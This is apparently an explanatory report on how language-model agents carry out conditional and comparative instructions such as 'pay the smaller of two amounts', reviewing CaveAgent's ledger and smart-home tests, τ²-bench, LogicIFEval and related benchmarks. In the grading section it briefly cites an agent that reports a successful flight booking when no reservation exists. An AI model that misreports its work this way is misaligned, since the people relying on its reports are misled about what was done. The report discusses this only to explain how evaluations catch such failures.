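# Conditional and comparative instructions as a test of language-model agents

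## What is a state-dependent instruction, and how does it differ from a fixed one?

A fixed instruction tells an AI agent exactly what to do, as in "pay 195 toward the loan", while a state-dependent instruction makes the action depend on the current state of the account and loan, as in "pay the smaller of 15% of the balance or 15% of the loan". With 1,300 in the account and a loan of 2,160, both instructions lead to a payment of 195, because 15% of the balance is 195 and 15% of the loan is 324. If the balance grows to 2,400, 15% of it is 360, so the state-dependent instruction now requires a payment of 324, and an agent that pays 195 is wrong. Ran, Wan and colleagues gave agents this state-dependent instruction in a simulated bank ledger in *CaveAgent* (2026).

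"Pay 195" is a fixed instruction because its correct action is the same whatever the state of the account. The "smaller of" wording is a state-dependent instruction because its correct action changes with the values the agent finds. People give state-dependent instructions when they don't know the values or expect them to change before the agent gets to work. These instructions are also useful for testing agents, since an agent can carry out a fixed instruction without looking at anything.

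### The agent loop

In this report, an agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools and reading their results until a task is done. The model itself only produces text, so a program has to run the tools. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes the steps. The program sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a format for its arguments. The model replies with a structured call, such as a request for the balance of a certain account. The program runs the call and sends back the result, usually as a string of text. The model then writes a final answer or makes another call. Developers call this process function calling, and they call the software that runs the loop the harness. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the harness together.

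The instruction "pay 195" needs only one call. The "smaller of" instruction needs at least two, first to read the account and then to pay, because the amount in the payment call has to be a number. Ran and colleagues criticize function calling in general on these grounds. They argue that the call format cannot express loops, conditions or one value's dependence on another, so the model has to work these out across several turns of text. A model can send several calls in one turn, but it writes all of them before any result comes back. If it sends the balance check and the payment together, it has settled the amount before seeing the balance.

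The runtime state is the set of values in the agent's environment at the moment it acts, such as balances, dates, records and device settings. The model has access to this state only through the text that earlier calls returned, which may be incomplete or out of date. Suppose the agent read a balance of 1,300 minutes ago and a deposit of 800 has arrived since. The right payment has risen from 195 to 315, but the model's text still shows the old balance.

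*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer under a written company policy, using tools that read and change a database. Each task passes or fails on a selection of checks, which can include the final contents of the database and whether the expected calls appear in the record. Like the deposit example, the benchmark's formal description distinguishes the state of the world, meaning the databases, from the observations that each tool call returns.

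### The definition, and some awkward cases

Suppose s is the runtime state and f(s) is the correct action in that state. For a fixed instruction, f is constant, so f(s) might be "pay 195" for every s. For a state-dependent instruction, f takes different values in at least two states. In the loan example, only the balance b and the loan l matter, and f(b, l) is a payment of min(0.15b, 0.15l). Doing nothing counts as an action, so f can also take the value "leave everything alone".

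If a model sees the same text in two states of the environment that call for different actions, it can't tell the states apart, and whatever it does will be wrong in at least one of them. It needs to look at the environment again, because better reasoning can't supply the missing information.

Often more than one action is acceptable, and f(s) should then be the set of acceptable actions. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) use such sets in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, a study of where agents' decisions fail, to test whether an agent has enough information. They count a collection of facts as sufficient if at least one action is correct across all states consistent with those facts. By this test, a fixed instruction is the limiting case in which the agent needs no facts.

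Whether an instruction is fixed can depend on the tools. "Turn airplane mode off" is fixed if the agent has a tool that sets the mode to off. In τ²-bench, the customer's phone has a toggle instead, which reverses the current setting, so the right action is one call if airplane mode is on and no call if it is already off. The condition can also come from a policy rather than the request. If the airline's policy forbids cancelling a basic-economy ticket more than 24 hours after booking, the right action for "Cancel my ticket" depends on the fare and the time of booking.

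Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *State-Grounded Conditioning*, give much the same definition for a different kind of product, a conversational coach for players of a competitive game. They divide the model's input into static context, such as its standing prompt, and live state, such as what the player owns right now, and they treat the right direction for a reply as dependent on the live state. A recommendation can be relevant and complete but still wrong for this player, for instance if it relies on a skill the player hasn't unlocked. They call this direction drift. Their reference answers come from human annotators because good coaching is partly a matter of judgment, whereas a calculator can supply the reference answer for the loan payment.

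### Kinds of state-dependent instruction

Four kinds come up repeatedly, and each gives different correct actions in different states:

| Kind | Instruction | One state | Another state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | "If the loan is below the balance, upgrade the account" | Loan 1,172, balance 1,646: upgrade | Loan 1,965, balance 1,105: do nothing |
| Comparative | "Pay the smaller of 15% of the balance or 15% of the loan" | Balance 1,300, loan 2,160: pay 195 | Balance 2,400, loan 2,160: pay 324 |
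| Relative | "Turn up the music" | Volume 50%: set it to 60% | Volume 60%: set it to 70% |
| Standing | "If the temperature drops below 10°C, set the heating to 22°C" | 12°C: keep watching | 9°C: set the heating |

A conditional instruction has the form "if X, do Y", with or without an "otherwise". Each course of action it can lead to is called a branch. If there is no "otherwise", one branch is to do nothing. An agent that checks the condition, finds it false and leaves the environment unchanged has fully carried out such an instruction. This is called correct non-action.

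A comparative instruction selects an amount or an object by comparing candidates. It can always be rewritten as a conditional (if the balance is below the loan, pay 15% of the balance; otherwise pay 15% of the loan), but this makes it harder to see how much the agent may have to read. To follow "Give the job to the person with the fewest tasks", the agent needs a task count for everyone on the team. An agent that checks only three of twelve people will still return a plausible name.

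Relative instructions specify a change instead of a value, so the agent needs to know the current level and have a convention for how much "a bit" is. Ran and colleagues, whose smart-home test supplies the music example, avoid this vagueness by defining levels in advance, with medium music at 40% and party music at 60%.

The condition in a standing instruction may come true later, while the agent is doing something else. Standing instructions are often worded like ordinary conditionals. For example, "If it's below 10°C, turn the heating on" could mean checking once now or checking all night. An agent that checks once, sees 12°C and stops has followed the instruction only if it meant a single check.

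### Five steps at which an agent can fail

To carry out a state-dependent instruction, an agent has to get through five steps.

1. Notice that a condition applies. An agent that picks "pay 15% of the balance" out of the sentence and drops the rest has failed already.
2. Read the current values. It may read the balance and not the loan, or rely on a figure from before the last deposit.
3. Compute and compare. Suppose it works out 15% of 2,160 as 234. With a balance of 1,300 the slip is harmless, because 195 is still the smaller amount. With a balance of 2,400 the agent pays 234 instead of 324.
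4. Choose the branch. It can have both amounts right and take the larger.
5. Act, or refrain. It can know exactly what to pay and never make the payment, or find a condition false and change something anyway.

Ran and colleagues found these failures among 24 retail tasks from τ²-bench that a function-calling agent had failed and their own system had passed. The most common fault, at 37.5%, was that the agent retrieved the information it needed but never carried out the final return or cancellation. In other cases, it checked one recent order when the request required searching all of them. One task had a fallback rule to cancel the order if the replacement item cost more than $3,000, but the agent tried to make the replacement regardless of the price. The percentage doesn't apply to function calling in general because the sample included only tasks that their own system had passed and the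 agent had failed.

A wrong final action doesn't show which step failed. To find out, Li and colleagues asked models what to do next and, separately, simple factual questions about the same situation, such as whether the last action had succeeded. They tested eighteen models on 19,663 situations. Among the six most accurate, between 73% and 85% of the wrong actions came in situations where the model had answered every factual question correctly. The questions therefore detected misreading in only a minority of these errors, though they may have missed a fact that the decision needed. To address this, Li and colleagues also generated situations where the facts they asked about provably determine the action. Models that could read all the facts, and could decide perfectly when given the facts alone, were still 20 to 45 percentage points less accurate when they had to do both from the raw record.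 Seventeen of the eighteen models are fast ones that pick from a list of options without writing out any reasoning. The exception, OpenAI's GPT-6.1, made the fewest errors, choosing correctly 88% of the time, but 85% of its errors came in situations where it had answered every factual question correctly.

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), Pai and Xian made a similar distinction in a longer task. They ran models through 196 dependent tool calls and counted errors about the state separately from arithmetic errors. Some of the experiments in the following sections test the five steps individually, and others test them all at once.

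### How errors compound

Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and each instruction takes five steps. It then carries out one instruction correctly about 95% of the time (0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95). Twenty instructions in a row take a hundred steps, so the agent gets through all twenty without an error about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). The chance of an unbroken run falls below one half at the fourteenth instruction. At 99.9% per step, the agent gets through all twenty about 90% of the time.

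This illustration assumes that errors are independent, that every step is equally risky and that the agent never catches its own mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the same formula, also as an illustration, and then report measurements that don't fit it. They gave models a dictionary that assigns numbers to words, supplied one word per turn, and had the models keep a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but within 15 turns even Qwen3-32B, the best of those answering without written reasoning, had made an error in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. The models' own earlier errors were part of the cause, since accuracy at turn 100 dropped further when Sinha and colleagues planted wrong totals in the earlier turns. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did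 not have this weakness, which suggests that it matters less for current agents than for the 2025 models that answered without reasoning.

More generally, it is unsettled how the risk of failure changes over a long task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that the risk is constant for each minute the task would take a human, which gives every agent a half-life. In 2026 he abandoned this view and concluded that the risk falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the success curves he relied on can't establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, can produce the same curve as a falling risk. Zhao's own estimates, from repeated runs of the same tasks, suggest a rising risk for five leading models, but they depend on assumptions that can't be tested with the data.

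The calculation is too pessimistic in counting every mistake as a failure, because an agent can make a mistake and still do the right thing. Choosing at random between two branches would be right half the time. In the tests by Li and colleagues, the six most accurate systems chose a correct action in 62% to 70% of the situations where they had got at least one fact wrong.

### How testers grade an agent

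Final-state grading compares the environment after the task with the expected result. Trajectory grading also scores the agent's recorded reads and actions, in order. Anthropic illustrates why the final state matters with a flight-booking agent that reports a successful booking when the database may hold no reservation. Final-state grading catches that failure but misses an agent that pays 195 without checking the account when 195 happens to be the right amount.

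Both methods need an answer key, and the key for a state-dependent instruction is easy to get wrong. The tester can copy the answer from a fixed instruction like "pay 195", but for one that says "the smaller of", the tester has to work it out from the starting values, much as the agent does. Sierra, the company behind τ²-bench, has since revised airline, retail and telecom tasks in the benchmark family, partly because some of the expected actions were incorrect.

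## How do agents handle a bank ledger with rules such as "pay the smaller of two amounts"?

Three of the four models that Ran and colleagues tested on a bank ledger got all 40 instructions right, and the fourth got 34. The models wrote short Python programs instead of using function calling. These programs ran against the stored balance and loan, so a model could write the rule "take the smaller amount" and leave Python to apply it. The scores are good evidence that these models could keep accounts over a long conversation, but weaker evidence that they could handle conditions, because an agent that ignored every condition would have passed all the conditional and comparative examples that Ran and colleagues published.

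### How CaveAgent works

A function-calling agent has to output the correct action, f(s) in the previous section's notation, while an agent that writes code can write the rule f that produces it.

CaveAgent, the system that Ran and colleagues built, keeps a Python session open for the whole conversation, so variables persist between messages as they do between notebook cells. At the start, the harness puts variables and functions into the session and gives the model each variable's name, type and description, but not its value. When the user sends a message, the model replies with a block of Python. The harness checks the block for forbidden operations, such as unauthorized imports, then runs it and adds any printed output to the model's text. If the output is too long, the harness returns an error with an instruction to print a summary instead. The model can then write another block or answer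 the user.

The loan payment from the previous section could look like this:

```python
payment = int(min(balance * 0.15, loan_balance * 0.15))
balance -= payment
loan_balance -= payment
```

These lines pay the right amount in both of the previous section's cases, and the model doesn't need to read the balance or the loan. The model has to recognize the comparison and translate it correctly into code. Python then reads the values, does the arithmetic, picks the smaller amount and makes the payment.

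The translation can still go wrong. Suppose a program subtracts 15% of the balance from the balance, then recalculates 15% of the balance to subtract from the loan. If the balance starts at 1,300, the program takes 195 off the balance but only 165 off the loan, because the balance has fallen to 1,105 by then. Rounding can also cause errors. The ledger test requires whole numbers with any fraction dropped, and Python evaluates `int(0.29 * 100)` as 28 because binary fractions can't represent 0.29 exactly.

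Keeping the values in variables also prevents some errors unrelated to conditions. When the next program refers to `balance`, it reads the current value, so the model can't miscopy the balance or use an old figure from its text.

### Carol's ledger

The ledger test, Financial Account, has 40 turns across two conversations. It applies final-state grading after every turn instead of once at the end, using a function that compares the variables with their expected values.

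One conversation follows an account holder named Carol as she pays down a debt. These are the turns that Ran and colleagues published:

| Turn | Instruction | Values before | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Set up the account | None | Balance 500, loan 2,000, interest rate 8% |
| 2 | Add the month's interest to the loan | Loan 2,000 | Interest 160, loan 2,160 |
| 4 | Pay the smaller of 15% of the balance or 15% of the loan | Balance 1,300, loan 2,160 | Pay 195, leaving a loan of 1,965 |
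| 8 | Pay the larger of 40% of the balance or 500 | Balance 1,574 | Pay 629 |
| 14 | If the loan is below the balance, upgrade to premium | Loan 1,172, balance 1,646 | Upgrade |
| 16 | If the balance is above the loan, pay off the loan; otherwise pay 75% | Balance above loan | Pay off the loan |

A paycheck of 800 at turn 3 raises the balance from 500 to 1,300. At turn 8, 40% of 1,574 is 629.6, which the test rounds down to 629. The upgrade at turn 14 triggers a bonus paycheck at turn 15.

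Each turn starts from the results of the last, so one early mistake can make many later turns wrong. If the model leaves out the interest at turn 2, the loan stays at 2,000. At turn 4, 15% of the loan is 300, still more than 195, so the model pays the right amount. But the loan ends up at 1,805 instead of 1,965, and the turn fails. The loan will stay wrong in later turns even if the model makes no further mistakes.

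A larger error can change which branch is correct. At turn 14, the balance is above the loan by 474. If earlier mistakes had left the balance 500 too low, it would be 1,146, which is below the loan of 1,172. A model that followed the instruction would then leave the account at standard. The bonus paycheck wouldn't arrive, and if the balance was still below the loan at turn 16, the model would pay 75% of the loan instead of all of it. These decisions would all fail the check, even though they would be correct for the model's ledger.

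A wrong loan payment affects this condition less than a missed deposit does, because a payment reduces the balance and the loan equally and leaves the gap between them unchanged. If the model had paid 324 at turn 4, the balance would be 976 and the loan 1,836. The gap would be 860, the same as after the correct payment. Missing the 800 paycheck changes the gap by 800.

In the published turns, the ledger changes only when the agent carries out an instruction, unlike in the previous section's example, where a deposit arrived without the agent's knowledge. A model with perfect arithmetic could therefore work out every balance from the conversation alone. The test measures bookkeeping and logic, and provides little evidence of whether an agent would check an account that other people also use.

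### The smart home

The other long test, Smart Home, also has 40 turns in two conversations. One conversation covers a weekend party over 24 simulated hours and includes the requests to turn up the music discussed in the previous section. When guests leave at 10 p.m., the model must lower the volume from 80% to below 60%.

Some of these turns depend on conventions as well as the current state. On the morning after the party, "open blinds" means 70% open, whereas a request before the party to open them fully meant 100%. A model could know the blinds' exact position and still fail by taking "open" to mean fully open. The ledger has no such vagueness, which may partly explain why no model scored higher on Smart Home than on the ledger.

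### The scores

| Model | Financial Account | Smart Home |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 97.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 100% | 90% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 85% | 77.5% |

All four models date from 2025, so the results are not direct evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. Of the three models whose size is public, Qwen3 Coder is by far the smallest, with 30 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V3.2 has 685 billion and Kimi K2 has about a trillion.

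Forty turns is a small sample. If the turns were independent, Qwen3 Coder's 34 out of 40 would have a 95% Wilson interval (a standard range of plausible values for the true success rate) of about 71% to 93%. For a perfect 40 out of 40, the interval would extend down to 91%.

The turns aren't independent, though. Qwen3 Coder's six failures could be six separate mistakes, or one mistake at turn 15 of a 20-turn conversation that made the next five turns wrong too. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of turns in a conversation and ρ is the correlation between results within a conversation. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.2, a correlation chosen only for illustration, 40 turns would carry as much information as about eight independent ones, and the interval for Qwen3 Coder would widen to roughly 51% to 97%.

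A shorter test in the same study suggests that the number of stored values wasn't the main difficulty. Ran and colleagues had the models update between 5 and 25 variables over a few turns. DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2 and Gemini 3 Pro made no mistakes. Qwen3 Coder averaged 90.9%, and its score didn't fall steadily as the number of variables grew. It scored 80% with 15 and 20 variables but 100% with 25.

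### Would an agent that ignored the conditions have passed?

An agent could pass turns 4, 8, 14 and 16 without comparing anything if it always took the first amount named and treated every "if" as true. The first amount is correct at both turn 4 (15% of the balance) and turn 8 (40% of the balance), and the conditions at turns 14 and 16 are both true.

This may be an accident of selection. The careless agent would get four two-way choices right by chance one time in sixteen, and the published turns are only part of the conversation. Those turns alone can't rule out these habits, but the three perfect scores on the ledger do if the unpublished turns include a false condition or a comparison in which the second amount is the right choice. Repeating turn 4 with the balance above the loan would expose the first habit.

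According to the README of *cave-bench* (acodercat, 2025), the project's public benchmark code, a tester can also list the variables that the agent should read and write in each turn, and the software reports any that the agent missed. This check wouldn't catch the careless agent here. To pay 15% of the balance toward the loan, the agent has to subtract the payment from both variables, so it reads both anyway.

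The programs that the models wrote would be much better evidence than their scores. A program containing `min` compares the two amounts, whichever is smaller. Although the scores alone can't confirm it, the models with perfect scores probably did make the comparison, because `min` is the obvious translation of "the smaller of" for a model with a lot of practice at coding.

The results also don't establish that CaveAgent caused the success, because Ran and colleagues report no function-calling results for the ledger or the smart home. A model might have done just as well with ordinary function calls to read a balance and make a payment.

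### Does writing code explain the success?

Researchers had been using code in this way for several years. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) describes two earlier methods, PAL and Program of Thoughts, in which models wrote Python to do arithmetic and symbolic reasoning. In 2024, Wang and colleagues extended the idea to actions with CodeAct, in which an agent calls its tools from inside a program. According to the summary by Patel, Sen and colleagues in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026), CodeAct achieved up to 20% higher success on tasks with several tools, in 30% fewer turns.

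CodeAct also keeps a session open between turns. Ran and colleagues stress that CodeAct passes data in and out of the session as text or files, while CaveAgent can place an existing object, such as a large table, directly into a variable. They tested this on 30 tasks with stock-market data. On data queries, CaveAgent succeeded on 100% of tasks, while a CodeAct-style version and function calling each succeeded on 80%. On data analysis, both code-writing systems scored 100%, and function calling scored 10% because the tables overflowed the model's context. Carol's ledger holds only a handful of numbers, so it wouldn't cause an overflow.

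The τ²-bench comparison is closer to the question because the benchmark's customer-service tasks involve rules and a changing database. Ran and colleagues tested six models three times each in the retail and airline domains, with function calling and with CaveAgent. The table gives average success rates in percent.

| Model | Retail, function calling | Retail, CaveAgent | Airline, function calling | Airline, CaveAgent |
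|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 77.2 | 81.9 | 55.3 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 41.2 | 54.7 | 38.0 | 40.7 |
| Kimi K2 | 60.8 | 71.3 | 54.0 | 55.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.5 | 76.6 | 57.3 | 56.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.8 | 69.6 | 52.7 | 56.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70.8 | 76.3 | 61.3 | 68.0 |

CaveAgent scored higher in 11 of the 12 settings, but many of the gains are small compared with the variation between runs. For each setting, Ran and colleagues divided the gain by its standard error, √((σ₁² + σ₂²)/3), where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two sets of three runs. The gain is more than twice its standard error in only five settings: retail for Qwen3 Coder, Kimi K2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and airline for DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.5's retail gain of 4.1 points could be due to variation between runs, since its three function-calling runs ranged from 67.5% to 81.6%.

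The direction of the results is more convincing than most of the individual gains. If the two methods were equally good and the settings were independent, the chance of one method winning in at least 11 of the 12 settings would be well under 1%. The settings aren't fully independent, because all the models worked on the same tasks, but it is still hard to attribute the whole pattern to luck.

It's less clear that conditions made the difference. The previous section described failures from 24 retail tasks that Kimi K2 passed with CaveAgent but failed with function calling. The successful programs used loops in 92% of these tasks and conditionals in 83%. One program searched all of a customer's orders for the one sent to Texas.

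These percentages would mean more with a comparison group. In the same runs, CaveAgent passed 83 of the 114 retail tasks and function calling passed 71. CaveAgent passed 24 tasks that function calling failed, so the net difference of 12 means that function calling passed 12 that CaveAgent failed. The programs for those 12 tasks may also have contained many loops and conditionals, so finding them in successful programs doesn't show that they caused the success.

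For three models, some of the gain on τ²-bench may come from a format that suits them better, because writing code also helped them on a simpler benchmark. Ran and colleagues used 1,000 single-turn questions from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which ask a model to turn a request into the right call or calls, with no state to check and no branch to choose. Writing code instead of using function calling raised DeepSeek-V3.2 from 86.9% to 94.0%, Kimi K2 from 89.2% to 94.7% and Qwen3 Coder from 89.8% to 94.4%. The three closed models gained nothing on these questions but improved on retail, which fits the idea that code helps more when a task has many dependent steps. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro already scored above 94% with function calling, so they had little room to improve.

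The single-turn result also depends heavily on how function calling is set up. DeepSeek-V3.2 tends to make one call at a time, even when a question needs several at once. It scored 86.9% when explicitly prompted to make calls in parallel and 53.1% without that prompt. Comparing code with the unprompted version would have made code's advantage look almost six times as large.

Ran and colleagues' study of token use comes closest to a ledger test with a function-calling arm. It covers finance, smart devices and online shopping, with tasks in which later operations depend on earlier ones. It also includes a third kind of agent, which works through a command line, can run Python there and keeps its data in files. The success rates were:

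| Model | CaveAgent | Function calling | Command line with files |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 94.6% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 88% | 96% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 83% | 48% | 62% |

The command-line agent is a useful comparison because it can also write an `if` or a `min`, but its variables don't persist. It did as well as CaveAgent with Gemini 3.1 Pro and came within two points of it with DeepSeek-V3.2. For these two stronger models, most of the advantage over function calling therefore seems to come from writing code. Persistent variables seem to matter more for Qwen3 Coder. Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

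The study also suggests that code is more efficient than function calling. DeepSeek-V3.2 needed 145 steps with CaveAgent and 236 with function calling, because one block of code can make several dependent calls. With CaveAgent, it wrote 36% more text, since code is wordier than a structured call, but used 28% fewer tokens in total because it processed the conversation fewer times.

### Newer tests of calling tools from code

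Patel and colleagues compared code with function calling on 14 models released between November 2024 and July 2026, using 309 questions from a later version of the Berkeley leaderboard. Code matched or beat function calling for 11 of them. Two models in the GPT-5.6 family each scored 10.6 points higher with code. Three older OpenAI models scored 20 to 27 points lower with code because they wrote the characters for a line break instead of an actual line break, which crashed any program longer than one line.

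This comparison can't show how well code handles conditions, because its functions are stand-ins that return their own arguments. A request for a balance would return the account number, so a program would have no balance to branch on. When one call needed the result of another, the model worked out the intermediate value from its own knowledge and wrote it into the program. With code, six of the 14 models did better on these chains of calls, seven did worse and one stayed the same. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 80.8% to 96.2%. The advantage of code appeared mainly in the longest chains, reaching 18.8 points for those of 12 calls or more.

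Code also helped every model in *E-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-step tasks modeled on real products. Claude Opus 4.8 moved from third place to first when it could run code, and it did 93% of its work that way. But being able to write a condition in Python evidently doesn't make an agent reliable across a whole task. Even Opus 4.8 passed fewer than 70% of the tasks in all three attempts, and the weakest model passed only 21%.

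Writing the whole program in advance is a mistake for some tasks. In *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026), a study of AI agents that control robots, agents that chose each tool after seeing the last result succeeded more often than a program written beforehand with the same tools. A program can branch on what it finds, but only in ways its author anticipated. "Pay the smaller of two amounts" has two possible outcomes, and one line of code covers both. But a robot's grasp can fail in ways the program doesn't handle, and so can a bank transfer, for instance if the account is frozen. CaveAgent allows either approach, since the model can print a value and read it before writing the next block of code.

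## Can a model follow the logic when every value is in front of it?

Small language models can apply a single comparison almost perfectly when the prompt contains the value, but much stronger models still make errors on long instructions with many branches. The best model tested on LogicIFEval, a benchmark of such instructions, followed 85% of them correctly.

The tests in this section put every value in the prompt, so the model has nothing to look up. They mostly measure two of the five steps, computing and choosing the branch. The model also has to do this work in text, whereas in the ledger test it could use Python for the comparison.

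### A single comparison

In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) gave three open models the rule "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", followed by eight solved examples and a new number. The models have only 4 to 12 billion parameters, but they answered 96% to 100% of the questions correctly in English and at least 92% in each of five other languages.

Thavarasa and Sukumar also looked for the comparison inside the models. They ran a model on two prompts and copied its activations at one layer from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching. In some prompts they swapped the rule, so that a number above 5 meant "cat". Activations copied from a middle layer carried over whether the condition was true, regardless of which word the other run would output. A few layers later, they carried over the word itself. These models therefore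 seem to make the comparison before choosing the answer, which gives some support to treating the two as separate steps.

### How LogicIFEval works

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LogicIF*, built LogicIFEval from solutions to programming-contest problems. They chose problems in which the program simulates a long procedure, then processed each solution as follows:

1. A language model replaces meaningful names in the program with generic ones such as `x` and `arr`, so that a model taking the test can't recognize the problem.
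2. It makes the program more complicated and adds state trackers, which are counters that record, for example, how often a branch ran or a loop repeated.
3. It translates the program into plain English and checks the translation for missing steps, over up to three rounds.
4. The program runs on the test inputs, which gives the correct outputs and tracker values.

A model taking the test receives the English instructions and an input, but not the program. It can't write code or use tools, and it has to report both the output and the trackers. The benchmark has 426 instructions and 3,050 test cases.

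One instruction has the model combine eight numbers, starting from the last, and count the operations. After each operation, it must check whether it has just used the first number in the list, and stop if so. Zhang and colleagues published a failure in which the model checked too early and stopped before using the first number. It reported 21 after seven operations, when the correct result was 24 after eight.

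Zhang and colleagues removed test cases with very large inputs or with trackers that reached 50, so that failures would reflect the logic more than the amount of work. Reviewers with doctoral-level training checked a sample of 136 instructions against the programs and judged 97% of the instructions complete and correct. Even a perfect model might therefore fail a few questions because of faulty instructions.

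The generic names also make the test less like an agent's work. On WorkBench, a benchmark of office tasks, agents made mistakes such as comparing a percentage with a raw value. LogicIFEval would miss such mistakes, because a model can't confuse two kinds of quantity when neither has a meaning.

### How complex the instructions are

Zhang and colleagues score the complexity of each program with a formula:

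Score = 3D + 2F + C + 0.5L

D is how deeply the loops and conditions are nested, F is the number of function calls, C is the number of decision points (such as `if` statements and loops) and L is the number of lines. The loan rule from the first section could be written like this:

```python
def f(b, l):
    x = 0.15 * b
    y = 0.15 * l
    if x < y:
        return x
    return y
```

This program has one level of nesting, no function calls, one decision point and six lines, so it scores 3 + 0 + 1 + 3 = 7. (The usual definition of C adds one to the count, which would make the score 8.) A two-line version that calls `min` would score 3, so the score depends on how the programmer wrote the rule as well as on the rule.

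The programs behind LogicIFEval are far more complex. On average they have a nesting depth of 3.16, about 12 function calls and a C of 11.1, which gives a score of about 45 before counting length. The instructions average 662 words. If a model fails one of them, that is therefore weak evidence that it would get "pay the smaller of two amounts" wrong.

### The scores

Zhang and colleagues used the formula to divide the instructions into three levels of difficulty. The table gives the percentage of instructions that a selection of the models followed correctly. The last column is based only on the outputs, not the trackers.

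| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | All | All, outputs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91 | 90 | 74 | 85 | 93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 82 | 76 | 51 | 70 | 87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, no thinking | 69 | 38 | 24 | 44 | 63 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 50 | 28 | 14 | 31 | 52 |
| GPT-4o | 39 | 18 | 5 | 21 | 35 |
| Qwen3-32B, no thinking | 20 | 4 | 3 | 9 | 20 |

Even o4-mini, the model that wrote the instructions, followed only 76% of them.

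An instruction counts as followed only if the model gets all of its roughly seven test cases right. A model with an independent 80% chance of getting each case right would pass a seven-case instruction only 21% of the time (0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21), which is GPT-4o's score. GPT-4o may therefore have got as many as 80% of the individual cases right, though the true figure is probably lower because errors tend to cluster in the harder instructions. By the same calculation, GPT-5 may have got up to about 98% of cases right.

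The trackers make the scoring even stricter. GPT-5 failed 64 of the 426 instructions, but in 36 of those its outputs were all correct and only a tracker was wrong. Zhang and colleagues think such cases suggest that models may reach the right answer without following the intended steps. That sometimes happens, but the published examples suggest that many tracker errors are harmless. In one, the model recorded the largest size of a list at the wrong moment and reported 3 instead of 2, but nothing else in the procedure used that number. For an agent whose job is to make the right payment, the scores for outputs alone are probably the better guide.

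### What goes wrong

Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 sort the errors of eight models into five types. The most common were:

- misexecuting the control flow, for example by taking the wrong branch or repeating a loop too few times
- losing track of a stored value
- misinterpreting the instruction

Models seldom skipped steps or did them in the wrong order, and each type of mistake usually made up less than 10% of errors. Control-flow mistakes made up 53.5% of errors for Gemma 3 27B, a small open model, while Claude Sonnet 4 lost track of a value in 38.8% of its errors.

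This breakdown can't show how often a model evaluated a condition correctly and then took the wrong branch, because it puts wrong branches and miscounted loops in the same category. The categories also overlap, since losing track of a value may cause a model to take the wrong branch.

### Does it help to reason before answering?

Claude Sonnet 4 followed 70% of the instructions when it could think before responding and 44% when it couldn't. The gap was widest on the medium instructions, where it followed 76% with thinking and 38% without. Thinking raised Qwen3-32B's score from 9% to 31%. Few other differences could explain these gaps, because each comparison uses the same model with thinking turned on or off.

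Zhang and colleagues looked at cases that Claude Sonnet 4 got right only with thinking. In some, the model had worked out the answer while thinking, and in others it had written a detailed plan. Longer instructions have more intermediate values to track, so it makes sense that writing them down helps.

A benchmark about buying stocks gives a better idea of which conditions benefit. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *CONDESION-BENCH*, asked models to choose shares to buy at the start of a trading day and sell at the end, aiming for the highest profit. There were 15 companies to choose from and 251 trading days. The prompt contained recent prices, trading volumes, company accounts and news. Each request also set three conditions on what the model could buy:

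- a rule about the selection itself, such as "no healthcare stocks"
- a rule that depends on the data, such as buying only stocks whose price is above its two-week average
- a limit on amounts, such as a budget

The table shows how often the models satisfied each condition, in percent.

| Model | Selection | Data | Amounts | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92 | 97 | 100 | 89 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90 | 94 | 71 | 64 |
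| GPT-4.1 | 90 | 80 | 70 | 51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57 | 47 | 30 | 11 |

GPT-5 is the only reasoning model in the table. It did little better than GPT-4.1 on the selection rules, which need hardly any calculation, but much better on the other two. The other OpenAI reasoning models had a similar advantage. These are different models, though, so reasoning may not be the only cause.

Separate mistakes on individual conditions are enough to explain most of the low joint scores, which Hwang and colleagues take as evidence that models without reasoning struggle to handle several conditions jointly. Multiplying GPT-4.1's success rates on the three conditions gives 50%, and its measured success rate on all three together was 51%. Every request had all three conditions, though, so these results don't rule out that each condition became harder because the others were there.

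*ComplexIF* (2026), a benchmark of conversations with several constraints, tested more recent models. As the number of constraints grew, the success rate on each one stayed about the same, but the chance of satisfying them all fell sharply. The Claude and open-weight models passed tasks with three constraints only about a third as often as tasks with one.

Newer models weren't always better at Hwang and colleagues' task. On a smaller set of days, Grok 4 satisfied all three conditions 90% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 60%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash 43%. Profit is a poor measure of logic here because it depends heavily on how prices moved that day.

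### Conditions inside long prompts

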